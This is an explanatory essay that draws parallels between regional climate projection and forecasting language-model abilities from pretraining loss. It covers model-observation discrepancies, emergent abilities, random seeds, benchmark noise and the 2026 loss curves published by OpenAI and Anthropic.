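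The observed record is similarly uneven. Aru and colleagues measured how many years of observations, counting back from 2022, it takes for the forced temperature trend to exceed internal variability and stay above it for all longer periods. It took only 10 to 15 years in the Arctic, the warm waters between the Indian and Pacific Oceans, and the tropical North Atlantic, and about 30 to 35 years in most places. The trend did not emerge even over 73 years in parts of the Southern Ocean and in an area of the North Atlantic south of Greenland that has had little or no warming.

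### When observed trends depart from the models

Large ensembles show the range of trends a climate model can produce. If the observed trend falls outside that range, chance is a poor explanation for the mismatch. Weather forecasters can check their models every few days, but climate trends take decades to develop, so researchers have only recently been able to run this test for many regions.

Simpson and colleagues classified 27 observed trends. Models reproduced 10 well, including global mean temperature, Arctic warming, marine heatwaves and the rising intensity of extreme rain worldwide. In seven cases the models got the direction right, but doubts remained about the size or the reasons. Six were outright discrepancies, and the remaining four were too uncertain to judge. The trends were chosen because they were prominent, so these counts are not an error rate for regional projections.

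The most prominent discrepancy between models and observations is in the tropical Pacific. Air there rises over the warm water in the west, flows east at height, sinks over the cooler water near South America and returns along the surface, in a loop called the Walker circulation. According to most models, greenhouse gases should have warmed the east more than the west and weakened the loop. Instead, in recent decades the east has cooled relative to the west and the loop has strengthened. Simpson and colleagues examined 495 model runs. Only one had a trend in the east-west temperature contrast as large as the average observational estimate, and only 20 had one as large as the lowest estimate.

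Models with more warming in the eastern Pacific also tend to have more global warming, and Simpson and colleagues consider it likely that excessive warming there has raised the models' global trend.

Whether models capture trends in western Europe is more disputed. In slides for a talk also called *The other climate crisis*, Shaw shows an increase in western European heatwaves of 3.5 to 4 times the global mean from 1979 to 2020, which models fail to capture. Simpson and colleagues also list the region's summer warming and drying as a discrepancy and cite research linking it to changes in atmospheric circulation. But in another set of slides, Shaw presents European summer heatwave trends as a success for models, citing Dong and Sutton (2025) and Yin and colleagues (2024).

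*Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI Emulator* (Rucker, Baxter and colleagues, 2025) examined models of the atmosphere and land that take sea temperatures from observations instead of calculating them. With observed sea temperatures, the models' range included the rise in western European heat extremes between 1981 and 2014. The simulated ocean, or its influence on the winds, is therefore a likely source of the European mismatch. The evidence is limited, because the test stopped in 2014 and one model with ten runs overestimated the European trend. Observed sea temperatures did not correct the models in the American Midwest, where they still produced too large a rise in extreme heat, or in the American Southwest, where they did not reproduce the observed drying.

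Rucker and colleagues ran the same tests on two newer systems, ACE2 and NeuralGCM, which learned from weather records. Their training minimized a global average error over hours to days, which the researchers stress does not ensure skill in regional trends over decades. Both captured the trend in heat extremes in western Europe, but only NeuralGCM captured the one in the Midwest, and both underestimated the one in the Southwest.

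### Variability, wrong forcing and wrong data

A model that responds correctly to greenhouse gases can still fail to match observations. Simpson and colleagues give four possible reasons: the model's internal variability may be too weak, the forcing researchers fed into it may be wrong, the observations may be biased, or the comparison may be faulty.

An older generation of climate models failed to reproduce a weakening of summer storm tracks in the Northern Hemisphere. The next generation succeeded, perhaps because it used different aerosol data, but researchers have so far tested that explanation rigorously in only one model. Scientists also believed, contrary to the models, that winter cold extremes had become more common in the north. The apparent increase vanished once they accounted for changes in where and when people had taken measurements. Models can also omit local forcings. For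 example, more intensive farming may partly explain the muted rise in extreme heat in the Midwest.

Other mismatches have shrunk over time. The March-to-May rains of coastal East Africa declined from the mid-1980s to the mid-2000s, while models simulated an increase, but the rains have since recovered. From 1983 to 2021, some data sets show a slight increase and others show little change.

Aru and colleagues make the case for internal variability in the south-eastern Pacific and the Pacific part of the Southern Ocean. At each location they fitted the equation

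local temperature = α + β × global mean + ε,

using observed local temperatures and a global mean averaged over seven large ensembles. The coefficient β gives the forced part, as in pattern scaling, and the remainder ε counts as internal variability. On this estimate, forcing has been warming both areas modestly and natural fluctuations explain most of the observed cooling.

The argument has two weaknesses. The method made systematic errors in the south-eastern Pacific when the researchers tested it on model runs with a known answer. The equation also assumes that forcing affects each place in fixed proportion to the global mean, so a forced change in winds that did not follow this proportion would be counted in ε as natural variability. Even after accounting for their method's uncertainty, Aru and colleagues found errors in the models' forced response in parts of the tropical eastern Pacific.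 Natural variability probably explains some of the Pacific mismatch, but the present evidence does not rule out model errors.

Shaw and Stevens consider the accumulation of such cases more important than any one of them. They suggest that the field may be approaching what philosophers of science call a crisis, in which researchers lose confidence in a dominant approach. They suspect that the problem lies in the assumption that what happens at small scales follows from what happens at large ones. According to the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *Regional climate signals pose new challenges for climate science*, large-scale circulation in the tropics can grow out of instabilities at small and intermediate scales, a mechanism that current models lack. The institute adds that it is unclear whether the discrepancies will last, and that they cast no doubt on the basic physics of global warming.

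### Extremes and damage

Damage usually depends on whether conditions cross a threshold, so a moderate difference in climate can produce a large difference in consequences. Suppose daily highs in a town average 30 °C in summer, with a standard deviation of 3 °C, and people begin to fall ill above 36 °C. If the highs are normally distributed, about two of the 92 days from June to August exceed 36 °C.

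In two of the CCSM3 runs, American summers warmed by 1.1 °C and 3.3 °C between 2010 and 2060. The town would have about five dangerous days each summer if it warmed by the smaller amount, and 17 if it warmed by the larger. The larger warming is three times the smaller, but it adds nearly six times as many dangerous days.

This calculation shifts the whole distribution up without changing its shape. If hot days warm more than average ones, the number of dangerous days rises more than calculated. Mankovich and colleagues warn that when scientists define the forced response in a large ensemble as the average over its runs, they can mislabel forced changes in extremes, such as this one, as internal variability.

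Extreme rain also behaves differently from average rain. A violent storm draws on the moisture available at that moment, so the energy limit on global precipitation does not constrain it in the same way. In the high-resolution simulations of *Scaling and responses of extreme hourly precipitation in three climate experiments*, the response to warming grew with the intensity of the hourly rainfall. Across the world as a whole, models and observations broadly agree that extreme rain has intensified, but the regional pattern is less certain.

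Flood damage has a sharper threshold. If a dyke is 5 metres high, a river that peaks at 4.9 metres may do no harm, while one that peaks 4% higher, at 5.1 metres, floods the streets behind it. The amount of damage then depends on exposure, meaning the people and property in the water's path. The same flood costs far more with 5,000 houses behind the dyke than with 50, and the town can change the number of houses or raise the dyke even if the climate stays the same. Projecting flood damage in 2060 therefore requires assumptions about where people will build and how they will protect themselves, as well as about future emissions.

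## Where predictability is lost between loss and task success

A benchmark score is several calculations away from pretraining loss. The loss is an average over every token in a large body of text. The score depends on the few tokens that form an answer, on the probability the model gives to wrong answers, and often on a long series of steps that must all succeed. Each of these calculations has an exact formula, so researchers can identify which ones weaken the link between a model's scale and its score. Chance adds uncertainty, because two training runs with almost the same loss can end with different abilities.

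### From the average to one task

A large improvement on a few tokens, such as the answers to sums, barely changes the overall loss. Even if such answers made up 1% of the tokens in a text and the loss on them fell from 2 to 1, the overall loss would fall by only 0.01, about a fifth of the difference the Hoffmann formula predicts between Gopher and Chinchilla. Someone who knows only the overall loss cannot tell whether arithmetic improved a lot or everything improved slightly.

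Averaging can also make abrupt changes look smooth. Suppose a model acquires 1,000 skills at different times, and each one suddenly lowers the loss by 1 on a separate 0.1% of the tokens. The average loss then falls by 1 in steps of 0.001, which are too small to notice on a graph. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) reports this pattern in real training runs. It groups examples whose individual losses change together and concludes that a single average curve conceals most such breakthroughs. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) describes a language model whose average loss fell gradually while its grasp of grammar within phrases changed abruptly.

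Researchers can get around this dilution by measuring the loss on a task's own answers. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, did so for nine benchmarks, using more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. The loss on the correct answers followed the loss on ordinary text closely, according to the formula

task loss = K × (text loss − E₁)ᵏ + E₂,

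where E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses that such a model can reach on the text and on the task, and K and k are fitted numbers. The fit was sometimes poor early in training. But it held even for a model that never did better than guessing on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions. Little predictability is therefore lost at this stage, as with the broad pattern of warming. Most of it is lost when researchers turn the loss on the correct answer into a score.

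### Right answers and their rivals

In a multiple-choice test, the option to which the model gives the highest probability usually counts as its answer. The correct option can therefore become more likely and still lose to a rival:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Probability of the strongest rival | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Probability of the other two options together | 0.15 | 0.10 |
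| Loss on the correct option | 1.20 | 1.05 |
| Correct option's share of the four | 43% | 41% |
| Answer | Right | Wrong |

The remaining probability goes to text not among the options. The larger model has a lower loss on the correct option but gets the question wrong.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured how much this competition reduces predictability. They tested five families of models, with up to 13 billion parameters, on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between the models' scores and the compute used to train them. On ARC-Challenge, the log probability of the correct option had a correlation above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When they divided the probability of the correct option by the total probability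 of all the options, only about 40% of the questions were still above 0.75. Marking answers as right or wrong weakened the correlation further. The other benchmarks showed a similar decline.

A more gradual measure does not solve the problem. The Brier score sums the squared errors in the shares a model gives the options, so lower is better. If the two weaker options are equally likely, the score in the table above rises from 0.48 to 0.57. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the Brier score did not restore the predictability lost when the wrong options entered the calculation.

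Schaeffer and colleagues argue that shifts in probability among wrong options do not cancel out over a whole benchmark. If probability moves from one weak option to another, the answer stays the same, but if it moves to an option that then overtakes the correct one, the answer changes. A benchmark score is steadier than the result on any one question because some questions switch from wrong to right as others switch from right to wrong, but nothing guarantees that these switches balance.

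The closest parallel in climate is tropical rain, which depends on how much a patch of ocean warms compared with the tropics as a whole. In both cases, the outcome depends on a difference, so a moderate error in one quantity can reverse the result. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that researchers could forecast the probability of each wrong option separately, since the probabilities of correct and incorrect options tend to rise together with more computing power, but they leave open whether this would work. For a given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

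These results come from older models and only from multiple-choice questions. But there is still competition when a model writes its own answer, because each correct token competes with every other token the model could have written.

### Tasks with many steps

Many tasks succeed only if every step does. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the whole task succeeds with probability

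success = pⁿ = e^(−n × loss per step),

where the loss per step is −ln p.

| Reliability of each step | Loss per step | Success over 10 steps | Success over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.105 | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 0.051 | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 0.010 | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 99% | 95% |

Raising the reliability of each step from 90% to 99% lowers the loss per step by less than 0.1, but it raises the success rate on a 50-step task from under 1% to about 60%. Forecast errors grow the same way. If a developer expects a loss per step of 0.02, and the true value may be 0.01 higher or lower, the success rate over 50 steps could be from 22% to 61%.

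Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a December 2023 blog post, compares such tasks to tossing several coins that must all land heads. It also describes an athlete whose jumps get steadily higher but whose chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply. A dyke creates the same kind of threshold for a river. The post adds that people may not know how to break a complex task into simpler steps until someone has solved it. A developer could then forecast the loss precisely and still not know which new tasks the model will solve.

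The formula assumes that one mistake ruins the task. A model that gets 90% of steps right but corrects 90% of its mistakes has an effective reliability of 99% per step. Tasks in a benchmark also differ in length and difficulty, so the average success rate rises less steeply than the success rate on any single task.

### Sudden gains

Competition and chained steps can both turn gradual progress into a jump in scores, but researchers have disagreed about whether they explain all such jumps. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. They wrote that emergent abilities therefore could not be predicted simply by extrapolating the performance of smaller models.

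In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of these jumps were a "mirage" created by the way researchers scored the answers. In one of their examples, models added two four-digit numbers. Performance rose abruptly when they counted only exactly correct sums, but more gradually and predictably when they measured how far each answer was from the correct one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as disputed for this reason.

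The choice of measure matters, but a gradual measure only partly helps someone who needs the sum to be right. Windows on Theory accepts that many abrupt jumps disappear under another measure, but rejects the conclusion that all emergent abilities are a mirage, because real tasks often require many correct steps.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared scores with loss instead of model size. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 benchmarks. On eight of these, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores were no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then they began to rise. Those four were MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from history to law; C-Eval,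 a similar exam in Chinese; a set of math word problems in English; and a Chinese translation of those problems.

To test the mirage argument, Du and colleagues rescored the two exams with the probability of the correct answer and with the Brier score, and the threshold remained. The Brier score had already improved somewhat before the threshold, but they pointed out that a better Brier score does not always mean a model is better at the task. The result shows that continuous metrics do not remove every jump. However, the Brier score also depends on the probabilities assigned to the wrong options, so it does not separate an ability from how the answer options compete for probability.

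The four benchmarks are weaker evidence for a common threshold than their number suggests, because two contain the same problems in different languages and the other two are similar exams. The value of 2.2 also applies only to the text and tokens that Du and colleagues used. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) offers some support from a much simpler setting, in which small models learned to continue number sequences that had appeared earlier in their input. Larger models acquired the necessary abilities after fewer training examples, but models of different sizes acquired each ability at roughly the same loss, except for the smallest model on one ability.

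A loss threshold limits forecasting because the scores of models with losses above it have no trend. If every model with a loss between 3 and 2.2 gets 25% on a four-option exam, researchers cannot tell from those scores at what loss improvement will begin. OpenAI avoided this difficulty in its GPT-4 forecast by leaving out problems that the smaller models had never solved. AI researchers usually learn the threshold for an ability only after a model has passed it, whereas engineers forecasting floods can measure the height of a dyke before the river reaches it.

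### Differences between training runs

A language model's starting parameters and the order of its training text are random, and both depend on a number called the random seed. Researchers can change only the seed, much as Deser and colleagues changed only the starting atmosphere in their 40 climate runs.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) used this method to study sudden gains. They trained small models to add numbers with up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds for each model size, and then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs formed two groups, one that added the longer numbers well and one that mostly failed. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size, but the most common score jumped from low to high between one size and the next. A researcher who trained only one model of each size could therefore have seen a sudden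 gain, even though the chance of success was changing smoothly.

An average over such runs can be misleading. If 30% of runs score 90% and the others score zero, the mean is 27%, a score that no run achieves. Zhao and colleagues conclude that forecasters need to predict both the probability that a model acquires an ability and how well it performs if it does.

They found similar groups in larger language models. Training 80 of these from scratch would have been too expensive, so they took Qwen2.5, a published family of models, and replaced the parameters in its last attention layer and its output layer with random ones. They did this 80 times and continued training each copy on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, the copies with 0.5 billion parameters split into one group scoring near 0% and another scoring 25% or more, while those with 1.5 billion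 parameters all scored about 25% or more. Guessing earns 25%, so the copies differed mainly in whether they had learned to answer in the required format. The experiment is weaker evidence about knowledge or reasoning.

The two groups of runs also appeared in the loss on the MMLU answers, so they were not just a product of marking answers right or wrong. The distribution of training loss across 80 seeds had a single smooth peak, with no sign of the split.

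In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied what changes inside a model when an ability appears. They used Pythia models, which have published checkpoints, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One task was to predict the next number in a repeating sequence. Some of the smaller models never learned it. At each of the two largest sizes, all ten models learned it, but at different points in training. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

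The ability appeared when attention heads, the parts of the model that determine which earlier tokens influence the next prediction, learned to select the right tokens. The repetition task needed two kinds of head: some learned to select the immediately preceding token, and others learned to find and copy the number that had followed the current one earlier in the sequence. Baherwani and colleagues took a checkpoint from just before a model could do the task and replaced the attention patterns in 16 of its heads with those from the next checkpoint. This recovered most of the missing performance, so the sudden gain corresponded to a real change inside the model, at least in these simple tasks.

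### Comparison with internal variability

The average result over many seeds is like the forced response in a large ensemble, and one run's difference from that average is like internal variability. Pretraining loss and global mean temperature vary much less from run to run than some downstream capabilities and regional climate impacts do. A single run can also mislead: a training run may show a sudden gain when the probability of success is rising gradually, and a climate run may show a drier summer when the forced change is towards more rain.

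The analogy fails in how results are distributed across runs. Climate trends usually spread around their mean, so a signal-to-noise ratio gives a reasonable idea of what one run may do. When training runs split into successes and failures, the mean and standard deviation describe neither group.

Scale also differs from warming in its effect on chance. In most of these experiments, chance mattered near the size at which an ability first appeared and became less important as models grew. More warming makes the forced change easier to detect but does not remove random fluctuations in winds and rain. Chance can still matter in larger models, however. Zhao and colleagues trained small models to turn statements into questions, using training examples that fitted two different grammatical rules. The larger of these models applied a rule more consistently, but some seeds led to the correct rule and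 others to the wrong one.

Developers can test a model as soon as training ends and, if the run was unlucky and the model is small, train another one. Nobody can rerun the Earth's climate. Repeating the largest training runs is usually too expensive, so most of the evidence about seeds comes from small models. Chance could also affect new abilities in the largest models if they appear in the same way, but the small-model experiments do not test that.

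### Noise in benchmark scores

Benchmark scores fluctuate even within one training run. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, found that the ARC-Challenge accuracy of models with 1 billion parameters varied by up to 1.7 percentage points across the last 30 checkpoints. They also trained 20 models of this size, varying the starting parameters in half of them and the order of the training data in the other half. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between these models also tended to vary more between the last checkpoints of a single run, so researchers can estimate a benchmark's noise from one run.

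Heineman and colleagues calculated a signal-to-noise ratio by dividing the spread of scores between models by this noise. In climate science the signal is the response to forcing, but here it is the difference between models. The ratio helped explain when small experiments were reliable. On benchmarks with a higher ratio, ranking training datasets by the scores of small models was more likely to give the same order as ranking them by the scores of models with 1 billion parameters.

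Noise also limits forecasts of scores. Across 30 benchmarks, the researchers compared the noise in a 13-billion-parameter model's scores with the error in forecasting those scores from smaller models. The correlation was 0.65, so noisier benchmarks tended to be harder to forecast, but noise left much of the error unexplained. Averaging a model's scores over several checkpoints improved the results, much as climate scientists average over decades to reduce the effect of single years. Averaging reduces small fluctuations during a run, but it cannot show whether another seed would have produced a model with a different ability.

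### Equal loss on the same training data

Despite these sources of uncertainty, models with the same loss often have similar abilities if they learned from the same data. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, call this the perplexity-capability correspondence. They rely mainly on Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who varied the size, training settings and architecture of their models. Most of these changes had little effect on the relation between text loss and task loss, but changing the training data shifted it substantially.

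Mayilvahanan and colleagues, however, measured loss only on correct answers, so their results don't account for the probability models gave to wrong ones. Lourie and colleagues compared loss directly with accuracy, using small models and a few easy benchmarks, and found that models with two different designs followed the same trend.

Du and colleagues found that models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters had almost the same scores on all 12 benchmarks whenever they had the same loss. They found much the same in published figures for Meta's LLaMA models, although the largest model did worse than the others early in training.

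This regularity can hold even when abilities are hard to forecast. It lets a researcher compare models at a loss that at least one of them has already reached. If a model with 6 billion parameters solves a certain kind of problem at a loss of 2.0, a larger model trained on the same data will probably solve it at that loss too. But neither model's results at 2.0 establish how well it will perform at 1.8. Lourie and colleagues likewise write that models with equal perplexity have equal capabilities "even when those capabilities are hard to know in advance".

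The results on random seeds are harder to reconcile with a correspondence between loss and ability. Near the point where an ability appears, runs with similar training losses can differ in whether they have it. A broad benchmark may hide these differences, because each run will by chance acquire some skills and miss others. The differences do not average out when a single skill, such as giving an answer in the right format, affects every question. The evidence therefore supports the correspondence better as a tendency across broad benchmarks than as an exact rule for each ability.

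Loss also fails to predict task success in some models outside ordinary language. Sagawa and Kojima (2026), in *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, trained models to fill in missing symbols in molecules written as strings, then tested how well the models could predict 36 molecular properties. Loss fell with each increase in model size, amount of data or length of training.

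Larger models generally also predicted the properties better. But when Sagawa and Kojima trained one model for longer on the same data, its predictions got worse on 26 of the 36 tasks as its loss fell. To make these predictions, they kept the pretrained model fixed and trained only a simple linear formula to read the property from its internal representation. When they let the whole model adapt to each task, performance levelled off early instead. Here, the effect of a lower loss depended on whether it came from a larger model or from longer training.

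The finding may not apply to chatbots. The model in the training-length experiment had fewer than 5 million parameters and went through its data four times, and its performance peaked during the first pass. But the experiment shows that loss can be an unreliable guide to ability even when the training data is fixed.

### AI weather models

AI weather models are an intermediate case. They learn from weather records to predict the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead, and their loss combines the errors in many variables, such as temperature, wind and humidity. Their loss resembles global mean temperature more than a language model's loss does, because anyone who knows the error and weight of every variable can calculate the total exactly.

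In *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained five such models on the same records from 1979 to 2020. The combined loss followed a power law as training data increased. Aurora improved most steeply, and ten times as much data reduced its loss by a factor of up to 3.2.

The individual variables did not all improve at the same rate. Aurora had the lowest combined loss and predicted the east-west wind near the surface best, but GraphCast predicted temperature near the surface best. Yu and colleagues conclude that the combined loss is "only a rough indicator" of a model's overall performance. A user who cares about temperature could choose the wrong model by relying on the combined loss. Competition among answers and right-or-wrong marking cannot explain this mismatch, because the researchers measured the variables on continuous scales.

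Errors can also build up in longer forecasts, because the model uses each prediction as the input for the next. *Towards Scaling Law Analysis For Spatiotemporal Weather Data* (Kiefer, Balaprakash and Wang, 2026) studies models that predict 71 variables six hours ahead, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps.

For six-hour forecasts, a power law described the relation between computing power and combined error almost perfectly. The fit worsened as the forecasts got longer, was poorest at about eight days and then partly recovered. More computing power also reduced the error by a smaller proportion in longer forecasts. For some variables, including north-south wind near the surface and humidity high in the atmosphere, the power law fitted poorly at long range even though it still described the combined error fairly well.

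Kiefer and colleagues summarise this as "many channels degrade at late leads", where a channel is one variable and a late lead is a forecast far into the future. Their analysis shows that the power law becomes less reliable for those variables, but not that models with more computing power predict them worse. Forecasts of those variables may still improve, but by an amount the power law cannot predict.

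## Models with equal loss and unequal ability, and limits based on loss

Language models that learned from the same data tend to have similar abilities at the same loss, but the evidence for this comes mostly from models that have only been pretrained. The models people use have also gone through post-training, and their abilities can differ a great deal at equal loss. This became much easier to check in late 2026, when OpenAI (on 22 November) and Anthropic (on 4 December) published the pretraining losses of their models. Both companies were also arguing about whether AI developers should agree on limits based on loss. Climate scientists had a similar argument about limits on global mean temperature.

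### Two records of loss

*OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the first model in OpenAI's record, and about 0.91 for GPT-4, the next. The most recent OpenAI figures, from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), are 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November 2026. Anthropic's losses fell from 0.313 for Claude 1, in March 2023, to 0.225 for its own unreleased model from November 2026.

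OpenAI tests its models on its own private code because that code is unlikely to be in the training data. A model trained on the test text could partly reproduce it, making its loss misleadingly low. *GPT 4.5*, a page of online notes, quotes OpenAI staff who called the internal codebase their best test material because they know it is "not out there". Anthropic also uses its own code, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news item.

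Anthropic and OpenAI test on different code and divide text into tokens differently, so the lower numbers do not mean that Anthropic's models predict text three times as well as OpenAI's. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models give the same line of code the same probability, and the negative logarithm of that probability is 6. A model that reads the line as 8 tokens has a loss of 0.75 per token, while one that reads it as 24 tokens has a loss of 0.25, although its prediction is no better. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would correct for this, but the companies would still be testing on different code.

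Trends are easier to compare than levels, but dividing the same text into three times as many tokens also makes every fall in loss three times smaller, so slopes can't be compared directly in the way oaoage suggests. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, more cautiously reports that only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Percentage changes avoid the problem with token counts. Between mid-2024 and November 2026, OpenAI's loss fell from 0.904 to 0.732 and Anthropic's from 0.279 to 0.225, a 19% drop in both cases. The match may be a coincidence, since one codebase may contain more inherently unpredictable text than the other.

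### The acceleration of 2026

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out the company's unreleased model. Cotra and Denain report that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is the sevenfold acceleration. Other ways of fitting the trend give a factor of between four and ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

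The loss of Anthropic's models also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but METR finds this less clear. It fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview in April 2026, then about twice as fast from April to November, by about 0.043 a year.

OpenAI's curve could partly be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord raised this concern about its shape, and that OpenAI acknowledges that it used little test text. A small sample makes each figure less certain but matters less when comparing models tested on the same text. A more serious possibility is that newer models were trained on more code, which would have made their loss fall faster on OpenAI's codebase than on other kinds of text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) gives the share of code in the training data as an example of a possible source of future pretraining gains.

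Mowshowitz also mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokenizer introduced with GPT-4o. The new tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it usually needs fewer tokens for the same text, and the loss per token is higher. Without a correction, GPT-4o would look worse compared with GPT-4 than it was. That could explain some of the flatness before 2026, but not the steep fall after February.

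In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user called gw offers another explanation, accepting the figures but questioning what they imply for the future. gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, using computing power that had become available in the meantime. gw cites OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who described a model from about March 2026 as the result of two years of research. gw does not claim to know that this is the cause, but treats it as the default explanation until someone offers a better one.

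If gw is right, neither of METR's two slopes is a good basis for predicting the future, because the first was unusually slow and the second is unusually fast. From GPT-4 to the unreleased November model, the loss fell by about 0.05 a year on average. Extrapolating the slope since February means assuming three times that rate.

### No matching jump in ability

According to Techkoll, two indices of model ability did not rise any faster when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on it and GPT-5 scores 150. The other is a similar index from METR.

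The ECI had sped up earlier, while OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI tested several trends and found that three of four measures of ability, including the ECI, had accelerated. The best fit used separate lines for ordinary models and reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. The three measures mostly covered programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, so other abilities may not have improved as quickly.

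In a recent comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist separated the trend in index scores by company. OpenAI's scores started rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Many people attributed Anthropic's acceleration to AI agents helping with its research. nostalgebraist suggests instead that both companies may have sped up when they began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic did later. The data for each company are sparse, so the dates are approximate.

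### What post-training adds

机器之心 reports the losses and index scores of several models from 2024 and 2025. The scores are from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
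| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model like o1, scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, although their losses differ by only 0.002. GPT-4.5 has a much lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. The three Claude models have the same loss to three decimal places, but the last scores 10.5 points higher than the first. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one, so small differences between the two companies' scores mean little.

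Lower loss still seems to help. GPT-4.5, which is not a reasoning model, scores 10 points more than GPT-4o and has a loss that is 0.028 lower. Some of the 10 points may come from better post-training.

The losses in the table are for the pretrained models and the index scores are for the finished ones, so post-training could have changed a model's score but not its loss. Raschka describes pretraining as giving a model knowledge and post-training as giving it access to that knowledge. The software around the model, such as the tools an agent can use, then lets it apply that knowledge. Reasoning models also write long answers in which they can find and correct their mistakes. This can greatly raise the success rate on tasks with many steps without changing the pretraining loss.

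METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich propose a similar explanation for why loss and the indices sped up at different times. They suggest that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and that improving this skill can raise benchmark scores while loss hardly changes. Techkoll notes that they published this as a hypothesis in a research note, which METR reviews less thoroughly than its full reports.

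Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much of the overall progress in reasoning models with downloadable parameters happens at constant loss. At a fixed loss, their ECI scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best such models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. Measuring loss on code, web text or a mixture of pretraining data made little difference. Ivanov is unsure whether the result also applies to the leading companies' private models.

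### Loss and ability among the 2026 Claude models

Among Anthropic's models from 2026, the index has risen fairly regularly as loss has fallen. A straight line through Fable 5 and Fable 5.2 has the equation

index = 169.9 + 731 × (0.250 − loss),

so each fall of 0.001 in the loss adds about 0.7 points. It fits the other models that 机器之心 lists as follows:

| Model | Loss | Index | Index from the line | Difference |
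|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 | 169.9 | – |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 | 171.4 | +3.2 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 | 175.0 | +2.4 |
| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 | 178.7 | −2.9 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 | 179.4 | – |
| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 | 183.8 | −2.0 |
| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 | 188.2 | −1.9 |

The November model is the most interesting case because its loss is well outside the range of the two models that define the line. The line predicts about 188, and the model scored 186.3. Much of this error could come from rounding, since the losses are known to only three decimal places and the prediction could be anywhere from about 187 to 190.

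But this success may not be due to loss, because nearly everything about the models improved over the same months. In the LessWrong discussion *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (2026), the commenter Aaron Staley extrapolated the earlier pace of improvement from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 and got about 185 for mid-November. His estimate used only dates and was slightly closer than the one from loss.

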